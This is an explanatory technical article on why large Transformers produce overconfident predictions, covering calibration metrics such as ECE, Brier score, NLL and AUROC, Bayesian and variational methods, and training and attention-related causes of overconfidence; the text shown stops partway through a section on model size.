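# Why large Transformers give overconfident predictions, and how Bayesian methods try to calibrate them

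## What calibrated confidence is and how to measure it

A neural network that labels images or continues a text assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it ranks first. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, it is overconfident. Statisticians have studied calibration for decades, often using rain forecasts as an example. It became a regular topic in deep learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that networks at the time were more accurate than those of ten years earlier but no longer well calibrated.

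Most of today's language models, and many vision models, are Transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. People rely on their answers in law and medicine, and software agents act on their outputs without anyone reading them first. Yet calibration figures are hard to find. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no measure of calibration among the dozens of benchmark scores in each report.

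Bayesian methods are one family of remedies for overconfidence. They average the predictions of many networks that fit the training data reasonably well, rather than using the single network that ordinary training produces. Confidence therefore falls where the networks disagree.

### How a Transformer arrives at a probability

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the design in pseudocode, and the essentials fit in about fifty lines.

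The computation begins by splitting the input into tokens. Text tokens are common words and word fragments, such as "ing" or "pre", and image tokens are small patches. The network looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because word order would otherwise make no difference.

An attention layer then moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The layer divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2,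 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, as in the original Transformer, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in magnitude, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls when scores are this large because the gradients become tiny.

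The shares, softmax(QKᵀ / √d), are called attention weights. Elsewhere in machine learning, "weights" means parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The three matrices that produce queries, keys and values are parameters in this sense, but the network computes the attention weights afresh for every input.

In each attention block, a Transformer runs several of these operations in parallel (the original used eight), each with its own matrices, then joins the results and multiplies them by one more matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The original Transformer repeated these two steps six times, and current models repeat them far more. In models that generate text, a mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero, so each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

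At the end, a final linear layer converts a vector into one raw score per possible answer. These scores are the logits. A classifier has one logit per label, a language model one per token in its vocabulary. Softmax, the same function as inside the attention layer, turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Double them to 4, 2 and 0 and the answer stays the same while the confidence rises to 0.87. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so a network can be just as accurate with logits on quite the wrong scale. (Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data.)

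### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let Ŷ be the predicted answer, P̂ its confidence and Y the true answer. Then, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

No real model meets this condition exactly, and no finite test could confirm that one did, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. The condition applies to groups of predictions, not to individual ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time satisfies it, but its confidence scores don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

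The same model can be overconfident when its confidence is 0.95 and underconfident when it is 0.55. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers overconfidence worse because it gives a false sense of security. Underconfidence is also misleading, but it mostly leads to unnecessary checking.

A model can be unsure for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two ruler measurements of the same table differ, and five annotators may disagree about which animal is in a blurred photograph. More examples of the same kind do not remove this noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats but would improve with more pictures of them. Aleatoric uncertainty is highest where two classes overlap, and epistemic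 uncertainty is highest where there are no training points.

Standard calibration measures don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this matters in practice because each calls for a different response. If a question is ambiguous, the model should decline to pick one answer, whereas a gap in knowledge calls for looking something up or more training. Bayesian methods address epistemic uncertainty, so even a perfect Bayesian model would still be unsure about the blurred photograph.

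### Putting numbers on the gap

The usual way to check calibration is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots this share against average confidence. Points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

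Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin b weighted by its share of the N predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with two options each. It gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 right. It gives the other 100 at 0.65 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

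Two older scores grade each prediction separately, without bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, here averaged over the questions. At a confidence of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05 for a correct answer and 3.0 for a wrong one, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true answer approaches zero. In the example, the 20 wrong answers at 0.95 are a tenth of the questions but account for 45% of the total penalty. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It penalizes confident mistakes less severely than the NLL, because the penalty for a single answer is never more than 1.

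Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property because it depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, and ECE lacks it too.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering all of them by the same amount doesn't change it.

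The table compares the example model's scores with those of two altered versions. All three give the same 200 answers and differ only in the confidence they assign to those answers.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65, as the model gave them | 0.10 | 0.2125 | 0.659 | 0.62 |
| Corrected to 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.587 | 0.62 |
| Replaced by 0.70 throughout | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0.50 |

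Correcting the confidences improves every score except AUROC, which stays the same because the order of the answers has not changed. The last row, a constant confidence of 0.70, has an ECE of zero even though it is useless for deciding which answers to check. It also beats the original model on the Brier score and NLL, because the original model's overconfidence worsens those scores more than its ability to separate good answers from bad improves them.

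The Brier score can also be split into two parts. The original 0.2125 is the sum of 0.0125, the average squared gap, and 0.2000, the score that remains after the correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the general form, in which any strictly proper score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The refinement part reflects how well the forecasts sort the cases. The guide recommends the calibration part of the Brier score as a replacement for ECE that needs no bins. Its definition has none, but computing it requires knowing how often the model is right at each exact confidence, so some grouping or smoothing is still needed when hardly any predictions share a value.

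### How ECE misleads

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example similar to the constant forecast in the table. Of ten pictures, seven show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A classifier that ignores the picture and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Any method that pulls confidences towards the overall accuracy moves closer to such a constant forecast, so a fall in ECE alone is weak evidence that a model has become more useful.

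Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic works through an example of nine predictions whose ECE is 0.104 with five equal bins and 0.176 with ten. One of the predictions has a confidence of exactly 0.70, which is on the boundary between two of the ten bins. Putting it in the upper bin instead of the lower one raises the ECE to 0.236.

Nine predictions are very few, and the effect shrinks with thousands, by an amount that depends on how the confidences are spread. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE for two language models, LLaMA-3 and Aya, on exam questions in many languages. With 10 to 25 bins, the ECE for languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for LLaMA-3 and between 26.8% and 28.3% for Aya. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had the model write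 its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The answers clustered at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, and going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Under those conditions, a difference of a few per cent between two methods means little, but a halving probably reflects a real difference in calibration.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a bin holds 100 predictions at 0.91 that are all correct and 100 at 0.99 of which 90 are correct, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The measured gap is zero, even though each group is off by 0.09. Modern networks put most of their predictions in the top one or two bins, where this can happen. Giving each bin an equal number of predictions, instead of an equal width, spreads them over more bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) found that this also makes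 the ranking of correction methods more consistent as the number of bins varies.

ECE uses only the probability of the top answer. Pavlovic gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera model must choose between "person", "animal" and "no creature". Two models may both give 0.6 to "no creature", while one gives most of the rest to "person" and the other to "animal". Their predictions count the same in ECE, though the car should brake differently. Class-wise calibration is a stricter standard: of all the inputs to which the model gives, say, a 10% chance of "person", 10% must show a person, and likewise for every class and every probability. Multi-class calibration is stricter still. It requires the entire list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies, which takes far more data to check.

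Even for top answers alone, pooling the classes can hide much of the miscalibration, since a model may be overconfident on one class and underconfident on another. Nixon and colleagues measured an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Its ordinary ECE was 0.067, but the average of the errors computed separately for each class was 0.224. They then applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured on held-out data for its bin. They used one version that pooled the classes and another with separate bins for each class.

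| ImageNet classifier | Ordinary ECE | ECE class by class |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Histogram binning, pooled | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Histogram binning, per class | 0.083 | 0.156 |

By the ordinary measure, pooled binning removes nearly all of the calibration error, while per-class binning increases it. Per-class binning scores best on the class-by-class measure, but most of the error remains with either method. Each method does best on the measure that resembles it, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that evaluates a method on much the same quantity it optimises.

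Proper scores are a necessary complement to ECE, but neither can be interpreted without accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports that LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Its accuracy in Chinese was at chance or below. A model that is always wrong at a confidence of 0.42 has an ECE of 0.42 but a Brier score of only 0.42², or about 0.18, because its failures are predictable.

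### Confidence in a language model

A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax output. A language model generates an answer of many tokens, and at least two numbers could be called its confidence.

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer comes from its token probabilities. The model gives each token a probability based on everything before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Longer answers tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This raises the score in the example to 0.88, so the result depends heavily on the convention used. Both scores also depend on the exact wording of the answer. If a model answers "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris"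 the other half, each wording has a probability of about 0.5, even though the model always names the same city. Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single letter, whose probability can be treated like a classifier's confidence. This is one reason so much of the evidence on calibration comes from such tests.

The other is confidence stated in words. When asked how sure it is, the model writes "80%" or "fairly certain". This works for any task and needs no access to the model's internals. It is also what users read, along with hedges and refusals. But the stated figure is generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that token probabilities and stated confidence cannot substitute for each other. A model may be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other, so a claim that a language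 model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies which.

ECE and the Brier score also require each answer to be marked right or wrong, whichever measure of confidence is used. Exam questions, mathematics and code with tests can be marked this way, but nobody has yet settled how to mark an essay or a summary.

### Bayesian prediction

Ordinary training, called maximum-likelihood training, searches for the one setting of the parameters that makes the training data most probable. In a large network, many other settings fit those data nearly as well but can give different predictions for inputs unlike any in the training set. Using only one setting leaves out those differences.

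Bayesian inference keeps the alternatives. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible value. The result is the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in a thousand carries a virus, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time. After a positive test, the probability of infection has risen from 0.1% to about 0.4%, because false alarms among the healthy majority far outnumber true detections. For a network with parameters w and training data D, the same rule is

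p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the answer y for a new input x, a Bayesian model lets every setting of the parameters make its own prediction and averages them in proportion to the posterior. In practice one draws a limited number M of settings from the posterior and takes a plain average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

The average needs no further weighting, since probable settings already turn up more often among the draws.

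Suppose three draws of a network's parameters give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for a picture. The Bayesian model averages them to 0.75, whereas a network using only the first draw would give 0.95. On a picture like those in the training set, the draws might give 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, and the average would still be 0.95. The main attraction of the Bayesian approach is that it lowers confidence selectively, on pictures where the draws disagree. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it applies the same divisor to every input and does not use the disagreement between draws.

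The draws also make it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of a forecast measures how undecided it is, from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for an even choice between two options. If the picture must be either a cat or a dog, the average forecast of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is the total uncertainty. The three individual forecasts have entropies of 0.29, 0.47 and 0.97 bits, and their average, 0.58 bits, counts as noise in the data. The remaining 0.24 bits come from disagreement between the draws and count as epistemic uncertainty. The separation is less clean in practice. In Valdenegro-Toro's comparisons on toy problems, some methods gave high values for both kinds together, and methods often underestimated the noise.

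Averaging also doesn't guarantee calibration. If 95% of pictures like this are cats, an average of 0.75 is underconfident. The average is only as good as the prior, the model and the draws, and the practical problems start with the draws.

### Variational inference and the ELBO

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), is called the evidence. It is the probability of the data averaged over every possible setting of the parameters. Nobody can compute it for a network with millions or billions of parameters, so nobody can write down the posterior.

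Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions q_θ(w), which is easy to draw from and has adjustable settings θ. A common choice gives each parameter its own Gaussian, independent of all the others (the mean-field assumption). Each parameter then needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of values to train.

"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The target here is the very posterior that nobody can write down, so minimising the divergence directly is out of the question. Putting Bayes' rule into the definition and rearranging gives a way round:

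log p(D) = ELBO(θ) + KL(q_θ(w) ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(θ) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q_θ(w) ‖ p(w))

The left side of the first line does not depend on θ, so the two terms on the right have a fixed sum, and any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence from the true posterior by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The second line contains only the likelihood, the prior and q, all of which we can compute or estimate.

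The ELBO balances fit to the data against closeness to the prior. The first term is the average log-probability the network gives the correct answers when its parameters are drawn from q. Maximising this term alone would concentrate q on the single best-fitting setting, which amounts to maximum-likelihood training. The second term penalises q for departing from the prior, and optimising it alone would leave the network untrained. Each training step draws one or more settings from q, computes the usual NLL on a batch of examples, adds the divergence from the prior (scaled to the size of the batch) and adjusts θ to lower the sum. Prediction works as before, by drawing several settings from q and averaging their predictions.

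This method has two drawbacks. Each extra draw requires another pass through the network. And because log p(D) is unknown, the final ELBO doesn't show how far q is from the posterior. The training curve can be smooth even when the approximation is poor, so we need the calibration measures above to evaluate the result.

### Where to put the distribution

In this derivation, w can be any unknown quantity that the prediction depends on, not just the full set of parameters. Several quantities in a Transformer could serve as w.

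The most direct choice is a distribution over all the parameters, including the feed-forward weights and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. This is the textbook Bayesian neural network, and it requires the most computation because the distribution has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. It also requires a prior on numbers that have no individual meaning, and few people could say what they believe about one entry of a key matrix before seeing any data.

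A second option leaves the parameters fixed and treats the attention weights as random. For a given input, the weight that one token gives another is then sampled from a distribution instead of being a single value. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) proposed a version of this in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*. On the same small tasks, they compared it with placing distributions over all the parameters and over the final layer alone.

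*Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) places the distribution on the outputs of the attention blocks, one step further along the computation. It changes the attention formula so that a block's output becomes the mean of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose uncertainty typically grows away from the points it has been fitted to. The block then produces a variance as well as its usual output, and random draws carry that variance into the next layer.

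Bayesian methods need the least compute when applied only to the final layer, the matrix that turns the last vector into logits. The earlier layers keep their weights from ordinary training, so one pass through them is enough for any number of draws of the final layer. But if the earlier layers map a strange input to nearly the same vector as a familiar one, every draw gives the two inputs nearly the same probabilities, and the model is about as confident on the strange input as on the familiar one.

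## How ordinary training makes a Transformer overconfident

Averaging over many parameter settings addresses only one cause of overconfidence. Others lie in the training objective, the amount of data and the design of the network. These causes often occur together, but each should produce different experimental results, so experiments can help tell them apart. Most affect every deep network that learns to classify. Two are specific to attention: a slight change in an attention layer's input can change its output by any amount, and some attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) raise confidence.

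In pretraining, a model learns from a very large general dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Both stages usually minimise the NLL of the correct answers, which is called the cross-entropy loss when used as a training objective. Many chat assistants then go through reinforcement learning, which has a different objective and its own effect on confidence.

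### Cross-entropy rewards larger logits

The logits for one example form a vector, which has a size and a direction. Let s be the size (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) and u the direction, so that the logits are s·u. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, used this split to explain why training leads to overconfidence. If y is the correct answer, the loss is

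L(s) = −s·u_y + log Σₖ exp(s·uₖ)

and its derivative with respect to the size is

dL/ds = Σₖ pₖuₖ − u_y

The sum is an average of the entries of u, weighted by the model's probabilities. When the network ranks the correct answer first, u_y is the largest entry, so the average is smaller than u_y. The derivative is then negative, so the loss always falls as the logits grow, even though the network's answer stays the same.

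If the first answer is correct in the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the logits raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Tripling them gives a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so larger logits can always reduce it further.

Mistakes have the opposite effect. If the second answer is correct, doubling the same logits raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Suppose the network gives these logits to ten examples, and the first answer is correct for nine of them and the second for the tenth. The average loss is then lowest when the logits are about 2.4 times as large, which gives a confidence of 0.91, close to the accuracy of 0.90. Cross-entropy therefore produces sensible confidence as long as the network still misclassifies some training examples. But a large network can learn to classify every training example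 correctly. Training can then keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits, even though the network still makes mistakes on new data.

If this explanation is right, logits should keep growing during training. Wei and colleagues checked this on a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The average size of the logits kept increasing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories.

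Wei and colleagues ran a stronger test by holding the size of the logits fixed to see whether the overconfidence disappeared. They divided the logits by their size during training, so the network could lower its loss only by improving their direction. With ordinary training, the network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a familiar and an unfamiliar example image. With the size fixed, it gave 0.66 and 0.14. They also set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and applied it to six collections of unfamiliar images. With ordinary training, 49.5% of the unfamiliar images passed, and with the size fixed, 15.7% did. Fixing the size mainly helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images, so they also used temperature scaling to improve calibration on CIFAR-10 itself.

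*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) describes a training loss with an added penalty that pulls the logits of the wrong answers towards zero. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in a hundred categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Wide ResNet fell from 0.179 to 0.109, while its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.5%.

The growth of the logits also explains how a network can become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, so only its probabilities were overfitting. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that indirectly limits the logits. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well beyond the value that gave the best accuracy. Tuning weight decay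 for accuracy alone therefore tends to leave it too low for good calibration.

Temperature scaling is a quick way to check whether a trained network's logits are too large. It divides the logits by the number that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, and if that number is well above 1, the logits were too large. Any miscalibration that remains after this rescaling must have another cause.

### Fine-tuning on few examples

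Training can also make a network overconfident by changing the direction of its logits. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) gives the example of a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A confidence of about 50% would be reasonable, but a network that has learned to reproduce the label gives 95%. Fixing the size of the logits does not prevent this, because training can still turn them towards "horse". The paper argues that fitting such atypical examples trains a network to give high confidence even when the correct answer is uncertain.

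A small training set makes this kind of overfitting easier. Hui and colleagues tested this directly by training the same networks on less data. They used the language model Transformer-XL on enwik8, a body of Wikipedia text, and the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Network and training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, all of enwik8 | 77.5% | 0.093 |
| Transformer-XL, subset | 48.6% | 0.189 |
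| Wide ResNet, all of CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Wide ResNet, subset | 41.5% | 0.403 |

A network trained on less data will be less accurate, and a calibrated one would be less confident to match. These networks became less confident, but not by enough. The Wide ResNet's accuracy fell by 35 points, while its average confidence fell by only 13, from about 95% to 82%. The confidence figures assume that the whole gap is overconfidence, so that average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

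Hui and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained Transformer for text, on several tasks. In two of them, the model judges whether a pair of sentences or questions has the same meaning. The ECE was 0.131 on the task with about 3,700 training pairs and 0.058 on the one with about 364,000. The tasks differ in more than size, so this comparison is weaker evidence than training on subsets. But it also links less training data to worse calibration, and it reflects how people usually adapt a pretrained Transformer.

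During fine-tuning, a model may be growing overconfident if its NLL on held-out examples starts to rise while accuracy is flat or still improving, as Guo and colleagues saw. If you use only accuracy to decide when to stop training, you will miss this warning sign.

### A single setting of the parameters

Even without overfitting, a network that uses only one of the weight settings that fit the data is too confident where the others disagree. The size of this effect can be estimated with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) collects results for convolutional networks, including ensembles of ten. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble reduced ECE from 0.085 to 0.021 and NLL from 0.872 to 0.666, while accuracy rose only from 79.8%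 to 80.2%. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.010.

These numbers probably make this cause look more important than it is. The confidence of an averaged forecast cannot exceed the average confidence of the individual forecasts, so averaging tends to reduce ECE in any overconfident model, even if the only problem is that its logits are too large. A fairer comparison would first correct the scale of the single network's logits and then measure what the ensemble adds. It would also check whether the ensemble's members disagree more on the inputs they get wrong.

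Ensembles can also be overconfident far from their training data. Ye and colleagues showed this with points on a plane that form two crescents, one for each class. Their ensemble was uncertain near the boundary between the classes, but its uncertainty depended little on where the training points lay. Far from both crescents, its members could all make the same confident prediction.

### Inputs far from the training data

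A classifier's final layer can make it overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. The layer computes each logit as the dot product of the network's last vector and a set of learned weights. With two possible answers, the difference between the logits is zero at a boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. If the difference grows by 1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.88 at two units and 0.99995 at ten, whether or not there were any training examples nearby.

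Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked how often this is the real reason why networks fail to recognise unfamiliar images. They distinguished three kinds of failure:

- **Saturation.** The computer rounds the confidence of many images to exactly 1, so it can't rank them.
- **Extrapolation.** An unfamiliar image produces a final vector in an empty region far from the boundary, where confidence is high.
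- **Feature overlap.** The network maps an unfamiliar image to the same final vector as a familiar one, and no calculation on that vector can tell them apart.

To measure each one, they trained a convolutional network on one of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They then calculated AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. They started with the entropy of the softmax output as the uncertainty score. Dividing the logits by ten before the softmax removes saturation, so they attributed any improvement in AUROC from this step to saturation. Next they replaced softmax with a measure of how unusual the final vector was compared with those of the training images, and attributed the further improvement to extrapolation. They attributed the remaining gap between AUROC and 100% to feature overlap.

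| AUROC | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Lost to saturation | 0.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Lost to extrapolation | 4.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Lost to feature overlap | 7.4 points | 0.0 points |

Overlap lowered the score more than extrapolation did, although diagrams of softmax usually illustrate extrapolation. The figure for extrapolation even includes the separate effect of ambiguous familiar images, which rightly get low confidence and so look unfamiliar. Attributing 7.4 points to overlap assumes that the measure of unusualness was as good as possible. A better measure would shift some of those points to extrapolation.

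The starting score of 88.4% is high for networks that are often criticized as unable to express any uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues explain that deep networks learn to detect the features that distinguish their classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so its final vector is shorter and its logits are smaller. They tested this by training a network on tiny black-and-white digits and giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently had features resembling the digits.

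The experiments used convolutional networks and images quite unlike the training set, and they measured ranking rather than whether the confidence scores were calibrated. But Transformers have the same kind of final layer, so both extrapolation and overlap can affect them. A confident mistake is likely due to extrapolation if the input's final vector is far from those of the training examples, and to overlap if it is among them.

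### Attention can change its output arbitrarily fast

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. Ordinary feed-forward and convolutional networks have this property because each layer multiplies by a fixed matrix and applies a simple function, both of which can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Multiplying these factors together gives a limit for the whole network. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no such limit if its input values can be arbitrarily large.

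The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i gives token j the score a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a learned constant, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If xᵢ is 0, all its scores are 0, so it attends equally to all N tokens and its output is their average. At that point, the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ is

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. It can be as large as we like, and so can the rate of change. The reason is that the score is a product, so a small change in one token has a greater effect on the scores when the other tokens are large.

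For example, suppose there are three tokens, a = 1, and the first token moves from 0 to 0.1. If the other two are 1 and −1, the first token's output moves by 0.10. If they are 10 and −10, it moves by 5.8. If they are 100 and −100, it moves by almost exactly 100, because nearly all the attention has switched to the token at 100.

Ye and colleagues connect this result to overconfidence. They want a network whose outputs reflect how far apart its inputs are, so that an input far from the training data also looks far away to the final layer. This requires limits in both directions:

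L₁·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·‖x − x′‖

Here h(x) is the vector of logits, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps an unfamiliar input from having the same output as a familiar one. The upper limit keeps a trivial change, such as slight noise in an image, from moving the output as far as a change of subject would. Without it, we could not infer from a large distance between outputs that the inputs were very different.

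The missing upper limit removes a guarantee, but it doesn't by itself make a Transformer overconfident. The proof by Kim and colleagues concerns only the upper limit, while feature overlap is a failure of the lower one. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies the upper limit, yet it cannot recognise any input as unfamiliar.

The condition that inputs can be any size also matters. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model has finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded, and attention has a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. Most current Transformers also rescale each token's vector before it enters an attention layer. But a finite bound can still be too loose to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the known bounds grow with input size and sequence length.

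Replacing only the attention formula tests whether the missing bound matters in practice. Ye and colleagues did this with a vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, comparing versions at about 85% accuracy. Standard attention had an ECE of 0.066 and an NLL of 0.580. Kim and colleagues' Lipschitz version, which scores tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, reduced ECE to 0.048 but left NLL almost unchanged at 0.582. Another version, based on the angle between query and key, lowered ECE to 0.028 but raised NLL to 0.626. Only Ye and colleagues' own version, which also controls the scale of the scores, improved both, to 0.018 and 0.538. A Lipschitz bound alone therefore lowered ECE without improving the probabilities overall. This evidence comes from one dataset of small images.

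### Heads that raise confidence and heads that lower it

What particular attention heads learn can also affect confidence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Each head affects the final logits both directly and through later layers. They removed the direct contribution of one head at a time and measured how the model's overconfidence changed, on a scale from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1 (always certain). Most heads raised overconfidence, but a few lowered it, most strongly L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero).

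L10H7 mainly suppresses repetition. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia, a separate model family.

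These measurements come from one small model, and part of the account is inconsistent. McDougall and colleagues report that L10H7 lowers overconfidence, but also that removing it turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, when one would expect removal to increase overconfidence. They are also unsure why such heads form. Training may favour them because confident mistakes incur a high loss, or their effect on calibration may be a by-product of suppressing repetition. The same training produced heads that raise overconfidence and heads that lower it, so overconfidence can't be attributed to attention as such.

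### Size and attention are not enough to explain it

Guo and colleagues found that expected calibration error grew as they made convolutional networks deeper or wider on CIFAR-100. They did not claim that size was the cause, but the finding fits the account of growing logits, because a larger network can more easily get every training example right. Many readers took the result to mean that calibration would keep getting worse as models grew.

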